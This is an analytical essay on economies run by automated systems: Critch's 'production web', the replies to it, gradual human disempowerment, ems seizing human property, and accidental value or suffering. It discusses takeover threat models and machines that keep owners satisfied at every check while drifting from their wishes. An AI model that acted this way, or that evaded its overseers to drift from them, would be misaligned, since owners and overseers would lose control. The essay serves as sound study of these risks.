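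Someone might also create a loop on purpose. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research forever. He isn't very worried about this, because a charity with 0.1% of the world's money would direct only 0.1% of the world's production. But the selection argument suggests that this share could grow. If the charity reinvested everything and grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, it would own half of the world's wealth after about 690 years.

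### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which a closed economy forms without anyone intending it. Companies adopt software that manages staff, and those that don't fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and energy find it quicker to deal with one another, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The workers retire on generous terms. Goods become very cheap, so courts that judge companies by whether they harm consumers find nothing wrong. The firms make deals too quickly for regulators to follow, and even their directors can't tell whether the firms still serve people or merely keep them quiet. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the firms for their basic needs. The firms slowly use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which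 machines don't need, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and grow faster. He thinks every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives them all. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and she soon catches up. Changing a single firm's behaviour may likewise achieve little, so he wants people to weaken the competitive pressure as well as build machines that care about human survival.

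Christiano objected that Critch's story doesn't explain what happens to the proceeds. He accepted that competition makes firms invest efficiently, and that this makes it possible to predict roughly what all the machines will do. But it doesn't determine what the owners eventually buy. A firm that served its shareholders perfectly would also automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as cheaply as possible, then pay them. If food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did on everything else. The shareholders in Critch's story lose everything, and Christiano wanted to know at what point a machine that served them would have let that happen.

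He also argued that owners would give up very little by spending some of their income. Suppose everyone earns the same return, and a rival who reinvests all of it becomes 10,000 times richer.

| Share of returns reinvested | Own wealth compared with the start | Own wealth compared with the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,120 times | 91% |
| 95% | 6,310 times | 63% |
| 75% | 1,000 times | 10% |
| 25% | 10 times | 0.1% |

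In Christiano's example, most people save 99% and one person saves 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half during such an expansion. On the table's assumptions, it would fall by only about a third. An economy growing that fast could give everyone a comfortable life for a small percentage of its income. But the 25% saving rate in the last row is about what the world saves today, and people who kept to it would become ten times richer while losing nearly all their influence to anyone who saved everything.

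Critch replied that the owners' machines could serve them well from day to day and still lead them into disaster. In his version, an automated chief executive at first consults its board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the machine to go ahead without them, even after it warns that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. He also warned against treating an almost perfectly faithful machine as perfect, because a system that preserves 99.99% of its owner's intentions at each step preserves practically nothing after a million steps if nobody corrects the errors.

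Christiano thought that a machine plainly has the wrong goal if it keeps its owners satisfied at every check while drifting away from what they want. He argued that the scenario is dangerous to the extent that such machines are in charge. Competition might explain why people would use them too soon, but it wouldn't make trustworthy machines turn against their owners.

Critch then described a culture of people who cared mainly about power and efficiency. It might develop inside a country that wanted to preserve human values, and rival countries might copy it to keep up. Christiano asked why such people would gain influence faster than patient people who also invested their money, and didn't find the answer convincing. For example, if the power-seekers of two countries shared their discoveries freely, they would lose influence to firms that charged for theirs.

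Shulman pointed out that the United States, its main allies and China account for about 40% of the world economy and a larger share of its computing industry. Their governments can coerce the companies within their borders. If these governments had honest machine advisers, the advisers would warn them that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including the leaders. The governments would then have the motive and the power to stop it, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. Critch still put the chance of such a race ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more.

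Christiano's argument is stronger for things that people own and can buy, since nothing in Critch's story prevents a faithful firm from paying its shareholders. Critch's story is more convincing for things that nobody owns, such as the air. A firm that protected the air at its own expense would be in the same position as a fish farmer who ran the only filter on the lake. Firms also don't necessarily do what is good for their shareholders. Alexander notes that an automated company told to maximise shareholder value might do so even if this killed its shareholders.

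### Owners who no longer work

Christiano's reply requires people to remain owners, and economists have disagreed about how secure their property would be. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes an economy in which uploads, which he calls "ems", do nearly all the work and humans live on their investments. He suggests that ems would leave this property alone for much the same reasons that workers today don't rob pensioners. Taking it would threaten laws and financial systems that ems also relied on, and many ems would have personal ties to humans.

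The economist Bryan Caplan reviewed the book for Econlib and objected to Hanson's view that humans would be marginal in this world. He argued that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90% of the world's financial assets today. In his view, humans in the age of ems would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", as shareholders are now. Hanson replied in a comment that people should consider how much control shareholders really have over public companies.

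Caplan himself supplied an argument against relying on property. Hanson's ems think so fast that they live through thousands of years in one human year. If each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human wealth, and about a hundred generations passed in a year, the chance of a seizure would be about 40% within one year and more than 99% within ten. This assumes that each generation decides afresh with the same odds. Stable institutions could lower the odds over time, and Caplan expects employers to copy the most docile people anyway. Still, the calculation shows that property rights which seem secure by human standards may not last long in an economy that runs much faster than its human owners.

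Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any seizure of power or plot by machines. Economies, governments and cultures have served human needs partly because they depended on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A government that collected most of its revenue from automated firms would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content, much as some governments with large oil revenues neglect theirs. Losing control in one area could also speed up its loss in another. For example, rich automated firms could buy favourable laws that make them richer.

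Critics of the paper argue, much as Christiano and Shulman did in reply to Critch, that people who own capital, can vote and have trustworthy machine advisers should see the danger coming. The paper's argument therefore needs a reason why these people would let their institutions drift. Part of the answer may be that good advice to individuals doesn't solve collective problems. An honest adviser could correctly tell each owner that her firm will fail unless it automates further. People with little property and no useful work would also have fewer ways to put pressure on a government that ignored them. But early in the process, voters would still hold most of the power and could set up protections that would be hard to win later.

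Recent economic work supports the view that ownership would become decisive. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Wages settle above zero, at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, while total output keeps growing as people build more computers. Suppose that all human workers together can do as much as one unit of computing power. Workers then earn a tenth of the economy's income when it has nine units and a thousandth when it has 999, even if their wages haven't changed. Someone who lived only on her wages could buy about as much as before, as long as nothing she needed became more expensive, but she would have almost no influence over what the economy made.

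*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) considers what would happen to inequality if machines could replace workers completely. In the past, other people's savings tended to raise workers' wages by paying for machines that made workers more productive. With complete replacement, this would stop, and those who already owned and saved the most would become even richer relative to everyone else. The economy would then produce whatever a small number of very rich owners wanted. That might be much more varied than steel, but everyone else would depend on the owners' generosity. Trammell and Patel favour steep taxes on large fortunes and note that countries would have to cooperate, because capital can move to wherever taxes are lowest.

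Taxes face a further problem if the machines absorb much of what they produce. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, compare taxing such systems to harvesting a renewable resource like a fishery, where taking more now leaves less to grow. Suppose that a stock of automated capital grows by 5% a year before tax. If people take 5% of it every year, they receive a steady income forever. If they take only 1%, they receive a fifth as much in the first year, but the stock grows by 4% a year, and after about forty years their yearly income is higher than it would have been at 5%. How much to take depends on how patient people are and on what other countries do, because a country that takes 5% will shrink as a share of the world economy if its neighbour takes only 1%.

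## How much value would arise without anyone aiming at it?

Suppose people who want music, friendship and nature reserves end up with 1% of the economy's resources. Any value from the other 99% would then be accidental. Something valuable might be an input that production needs, an unavoidable by-product, or something that survives because production isn't fully efficient.

### Knowledge, play and trust

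Knowledge is the valued thing most likely to arise without anyone aiming at it, because even the most single-minded producer has to learn. But someone who wants knowledge only because it is useful will want a limited amount. Forethought compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who wants to be well read. Alice ends up with far more books, including many she will never open.

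The limit also grows slowly with the size of the economy, because a discovery only has to be made once. Suppose the first discovery would save a wheat economy 10% of its resources, and each later one would save half as much as the one before. If each takes 0.1% of the economy's resources to make, the producer stops after seven, because the eighth would save only 0.08%. In an economy a thousand times larger, each discovery would take a thousandth of that share, and the producer would make 17. The producer would also learn only what helps production, so it might understand soil better than anyone does today and know nothing about the history of poetry.

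Play and display might survive as signals. People dance, joke and throw parties, and peacocks grow heavy tails, partly because only the fit or the rich can. Suppose a contract is worth $6 million to the supplier that wins it. Each day of a festival costs a reliable supplier $1 million, but it costs an unreliable one $3 million because it has to borrow. A festival slightly longer than two days would leave the reliable supplier with nearly $4 million, but it would cost the unreliable one more than the contract brings in. Customers can therefore trust a supplier that holds a festival that long.

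Bostrom discusses this possibility and gives several reasons to doubt it. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, but advanced beings may instead reproduce by copying themselves. Inspection may also be cheaper than display, since professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. If an auditor could confirm the supplier's reliability for $100,000, the supplier would cancel the festival. Some signals are also pure waste, such as the ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest, at which rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of their own wealth. The point about inspection seems the most serious, because it applies to every kind of signal, including the beautiful ones. An economy with a single owner would have even less use for display, because its owner would have nobody to impress.

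Producers who trade also need to rely on each other's promises. Among people, this need has helped to sustain honesty and friendship. But Forethought expects very capable machines to make contracts that nobody can break, so producers could cooperate more than people ever have, even if none of them liked or trusted each other.

People sometimes come to value behaviour they first adopted under pressure. Forethought notes that the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the American government, and that most Mormons now disapprove of it. Producers who cooperate for profit might likewise come to care about cooperation. But if they then gave up output for the sake of cooperation, they would be aiming at it, and competitors who didn't give up output would have an advantage.

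### Beauty, patterns and leftovers

Efficiency might produce beauty. Bees build hexagonal cells, which divide a surface into equal compartments with the least wall. The shape only saves wax, but people find it beautiful. An efficient economy might be full of such shapes, and better technology wouldn't remove them, because the geometry would stay the same. However, a producer that has found the best design will repeat it, the billionth copy adds little to the first, and there may be nobody to see any of them.

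More speculatively, something worth caring about could emerge from the activity of a fully competitive economy. Such an economy might consist of tiny, extremely fast machines, each of which dies out if it ever does less than the most profitable thing. The machines would have no time for play and perhaps no experiences. Together they might still form large patterns, as firms today produce booms and recessions that nobody intends. In the Game of Life, a mathematical game on a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules, some patterns can copy themselves. If patterns in the economy copied themselves with small variations, they could evolve, and some might eventually become minds that studied the economy as physicists study matter. No machine would lose profit by taking part, because the patterns would consist of things the machines were doing anyway.

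But the patterns would compete too, and competition might strip them down just as it stripped down the machines. They might also be unstable. If a pattern is regular enough to last, machines can predict it, and by profiting from the prediction they may destroy it. Traders who expect a price to rise next week, for example, buy now and make it rise today. Even if minds did emerge, each might need an enormous number of machines, so the economy would produce few minds for the resources it used.

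Slack could leave more of value in a large economy than on a farm. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a producer that overlooked one in a billion would leave at least 100 untouched. Life around a few of them could exceed all life on Earth today and still be a negligible fraction of what the galaxy could support. This slack would shrink as the producer became more efficient. Any wild animals in the untouched places would go hungry and fall ill, as they do now.

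### Could accidental experience be bad?

Most accounts of value give weight to experience, but experience can make the world worse, as the pain of lame broiler chickens does. Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that useful computations might include suffering. Programs that learn from reward and punishment could be so useful that an advanced economy would run them in vast numbers, and some might resemble the processes that produce pain in human brains. A machine planning for war might simulate battles in such detail that the simulated soldiers suffer. Tomasik expects that even a paperclip maximiser would do science, perhaps including experiments on creatures that can feel, and would need intelligent robots for its mines and factories.

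He thinks there is about a 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. The estimate leaves out happiness, so it doesn't imply that such a future would be bad overall. He gives no figure for paperclip maximisers, but thinks that some might cause more suffering than a machine with humane goals and others less.

If learning machines can feel, the balance between their pleasure and pain might depend on which way of teaching them uses the least energy. Suppose that a harvesting machine brings in 20, 21 or 24 sacks a day, equally often, and that every unit of reward or punishment uses the same energy. Giving one unit of reward per sack would use an average of about 21.7 units a day. The machine learns from the differences between signals, so its designers can subtract 21 from each signal. It then receives −1, 0 or 3, which uses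 an average of about 1.3 units a day. Subtracting the median (middle) result always uses the least energy.

With these harvests the signals average +0.7, so there is more reward than punishment. If the harvests were 20, 23 and 24 sacks, the most efficient signals would be −3, 0 and 1, and the average would be −0.7. In this simple model, an efficient producer uses both pleasure and pain, and pain outweighs pleasure when bad harvests are further from the middle harvest than good ones. The model assumes that a stronger signal produces a stronger feeling and that a signal of zero feels neutral, but nobody knows whether either assumption is true.

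The designers could avoid punishment by subtracting 20 instead. In the first example, the machine would receive 0, 1 or 4, which would use 1.7 units a day rather than 1.3. Reducing Suffering's *Why Organisms Feel Both Suffering and Happiness*, also by Tomasik, asks whether minds could run entirely on such "gradients of bliss". He is unsure whether this is possible, and doubts that future robots would be altruistic enough to do it. In the example, a producer with no concern for the machine would save the extra third of a unit a day, though a little concern would be enough to justify using it.

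In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) considers what would happen if someone tried to produce as much pleasure or pain as possible. He calls hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and the equivalent for pain "dolorium". He expects the two to be equally efficient, since pleasure and pain make similar demands on memory, reflection and decision-making. People may find extreme pain easier to imagine than equally extreme pleasure. Shulman attributes this to evolution, because an animal loses far more offspring from a fatal injury than it gains from a single mating, but designed minds wouldn't have to inherit that imbalance.

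One commenter objected that a body can be damaged in many more ways than it can be healthy, so pleasure might be harder to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to damage because this was useful, and that artificial minds need no such tie. Knutsson (2017) raises the more basic problem that nobody has defined a unit of pleasure or pain, and compares Shulman's question to asking whether a unit of fear takes more energy than a unit of pride. He adds that hardware for pain might take fewer resources to build even if it took the same amount to run. Others doubt that the best pleasure could match the worst pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* mentions an Epicurean view that pleasure reaches its limit once all pain is gone.

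Even if Shulman is right that pleasure and pain take the same energy to produce, that doesn't imply that accidental pleasure and pain would balance. An economy could still produce much more of one because its work requires it. His more relevant suggestion is that hardware built for other tasks would produce orders of magnitude less pleasure or pain than hardware built to produce them. Accidental experience might then be bad, but much less bad than what deliberate cruelty could produce.

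The balance also depends on how much weight suffering deserves. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) cites draft work in which MacAskill allows for uncertainty between moral views and gives bad things such as suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things such as happiness. Accidental experience then has negative value if suffering makes up more than a fifth of it at a weight of 4, or more than an eleventh at a weight of 10. MacAskill still expects that failing to create good things will be more common than creating bad ones. But if an economy also produces a great deal of suffering, saying that it yields "little of what humans value" may be too optimistic.

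### Adding up the total

Let *s* be the share of resources that people use to aim at value, and count what they achieve as 1 per unit of resources. Let *e* be the average value that the remaining resources produce by accident. The total, as a fraction of the best possible, is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*.

Accident contributes more than deliberate effort if *e* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). With *s* at 1%, this threshold is also about 1%.

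| Accidental value per unit, *e* | Total when *s* is 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% |
| 0.001 | 1.1% |
| 0 | 1.0% |
| −0.01 | 0.01% |
| −0.1 | −8.9% |

When almost nobody aims at value, a small amount of accidental value per unit can therefore matter a great deal, and a small amount of accidental suffering can cancel out everything achieved by those who do aim at it.

It is hard to estimate *s*. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that billionaires give away about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. If all of that giving went to the right things, the threshold for *e* would be 6.4%. But generous people can aim at the wrong things, and if what they aimed at had only a tenth of the value it could have had, the threshold would fall to 0.64%.

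The formula also assumes that value grows in proportion to resources. If value instead levels off, so that a total of *T* is worth *T*/(*T* + 0.001), people who aim at value with 1% of resources would reach 91% of the maximum on their own. Accidental value of 0.01 per unit of resources would raise this only to 95%, but it would reach 91% even if nobody aimed at value. The claim that efficient production yields little of what humans value could then be false for a large enough economy, even if the economy's goal were completely foreign to human values.

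Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out a difficulty with such views. Even if goodness levels off, badness doesn't seem to, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. Suppose one solar system full of happy people is already close to the best possible outcome, while the badness of suffering keeps growing in proportion to its amount across the roughly 10²² star systems within reach. A tiny amount of accidental suffering in each system could then outweigh all the good.

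### Are the best uses far better than ordinary ones?

If value doesn't level off, the result depends on how much less valuable accidental uses of resources are than the best ones. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". For a hedonist, this might be hardware that runs the most pleasant experiences possible. The paper examines the hypothesis that the best use of resources is far better than almost all other likely uses. Stated precisely, the hypothesis requires the average value of positive but clearly less efficient uses to be less than a thousandth of the average for near-best uses. If accidental uses were typical of the less efficient group, *e* would be below 0.001, and they would contribute less than a tenth of the total in the example with *s* at 1%.

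Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss his epilepsy gave him. In a survey that Forethought cites, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

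Other evidence points the opposite way. For light, sound and weight, the strength of a sensation grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasant feelings may follow a similar rule. Forethought also asks whether someone would prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their life so far, or three days of the best experience possible followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the first option thinks that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have known.

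Forethought remains agnostic, because people may fail to imagine such experiences and evolution did not select for maximum happiness. The question is even harder for someone who values satisfied preferences, knowledge or beauty. The thought experiment is less reassuring about accidental value than it looks, because a mind that existed only to schedule wheat deliveries would probably have nothing like the best moments of a human life. So *e* could be below a thousandth even if the best possible experience were only a hundred times better than those moments.

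*Beyond Existential Risk* also rejects one bad argument for the hypothesis, which infers that almost every likely arrangement of matter is worthless because almost every possible one is. Its counterexample is that most possible arrangements of matter aren't cars, yet General Motors still makes cars. This is a fair reply about a future in which some people want valuable things. But General Motors makes cars on purpose, so the example gives little reason to expect value to arise by accident.

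### Paying indifferent producers

People who aim at value can spend their own share well and also pay others to raise *e*. Forethought imagines a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because their owners care about them less than he does. Similarly, a minority that cares about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds better.

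Suppose ordinary producers would need 0.1% more resources to switch to machines that enjoy their work, and the switch would raise *e* from 0 to 0.05. People who own 1% of all resources could supply the whole extra amount with about a tenth of what they own. The total would then rise from 1% to about 5.9%. The extra value would come from resources that belong to indifferent producers, but it would still be deliberate, because the people who supplied the difference would be aiming at it.

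Larger bargains are possible if groups want different places. If one group wants a pleasant, recognisably human civilisation in the Milky Way and another wants the greatest total wellbeing, the second could take all the other galaxies, and each could get nearly everything it wanted. Tomasik suggests that people who mainly want to reduce suffering should support other people's plans to settle space in return for safeguards. His *Gains from Trade through Compromise* recommends moral tolerance, democracy and global governance as ways to make compromise easier.

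Forethought points out that groups with similar values can have surprisingly little to offer each other. Two people who each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. A majority might also ban things that only a minority values. And someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who does. If people carried out even a few such threats, the damage could outweigh the gains from trade.

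In an earlier book, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, assuming that humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after considering that people might converge on good values or trade with those who hold them, then settled on 5 to 10% after further analysis. These estimates account for deliberate efforts to create value, so they would be too high for a future in which nobody aimed at it.

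### Futures left to machines or aliens

People who have tried to rate such futures disagree about how much value they would contain. One AI safety researcher considers a future run by a random alien species much better than one run by a superintelligent machine whose makers failed to give it the goals they wanted. Aliens would have evolved, as humans did, so they might care about something familiar, such as their young. A machine trained to perform well on chosen tasks would be less likely to, and might fill space with copies of one simple object. He is 90% confident that fewer than one in a hundred such machines would be conscious.

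He is also unsure whether many advanced alien species are conscious. If his understanding of consciousness is roughly right, he puts the probability at only a quarter to a third. Aliens that share some human concerns could also be worse than an indifferent machine, because beings that understand suffering are more likely to cause it deliberately. He thinks the shared concerns would probably do more good than harm, but describes his numbers as rough guesses.

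One reader objected that the ratings partly follow from the labels, since a machine with the wrong goals is bad by definition. Another participant answered that some wrong goals can lose far more value than others, and that a machine can give someone what they want by accident. For example, an alien who wants only to fill the universe with computing hardware might build a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi. The machine would fill the universe with hardware, and the alien would get everything it wanted. A human hedonist would get what they wanted from the same machine only if calculating pi happened to be blissful.
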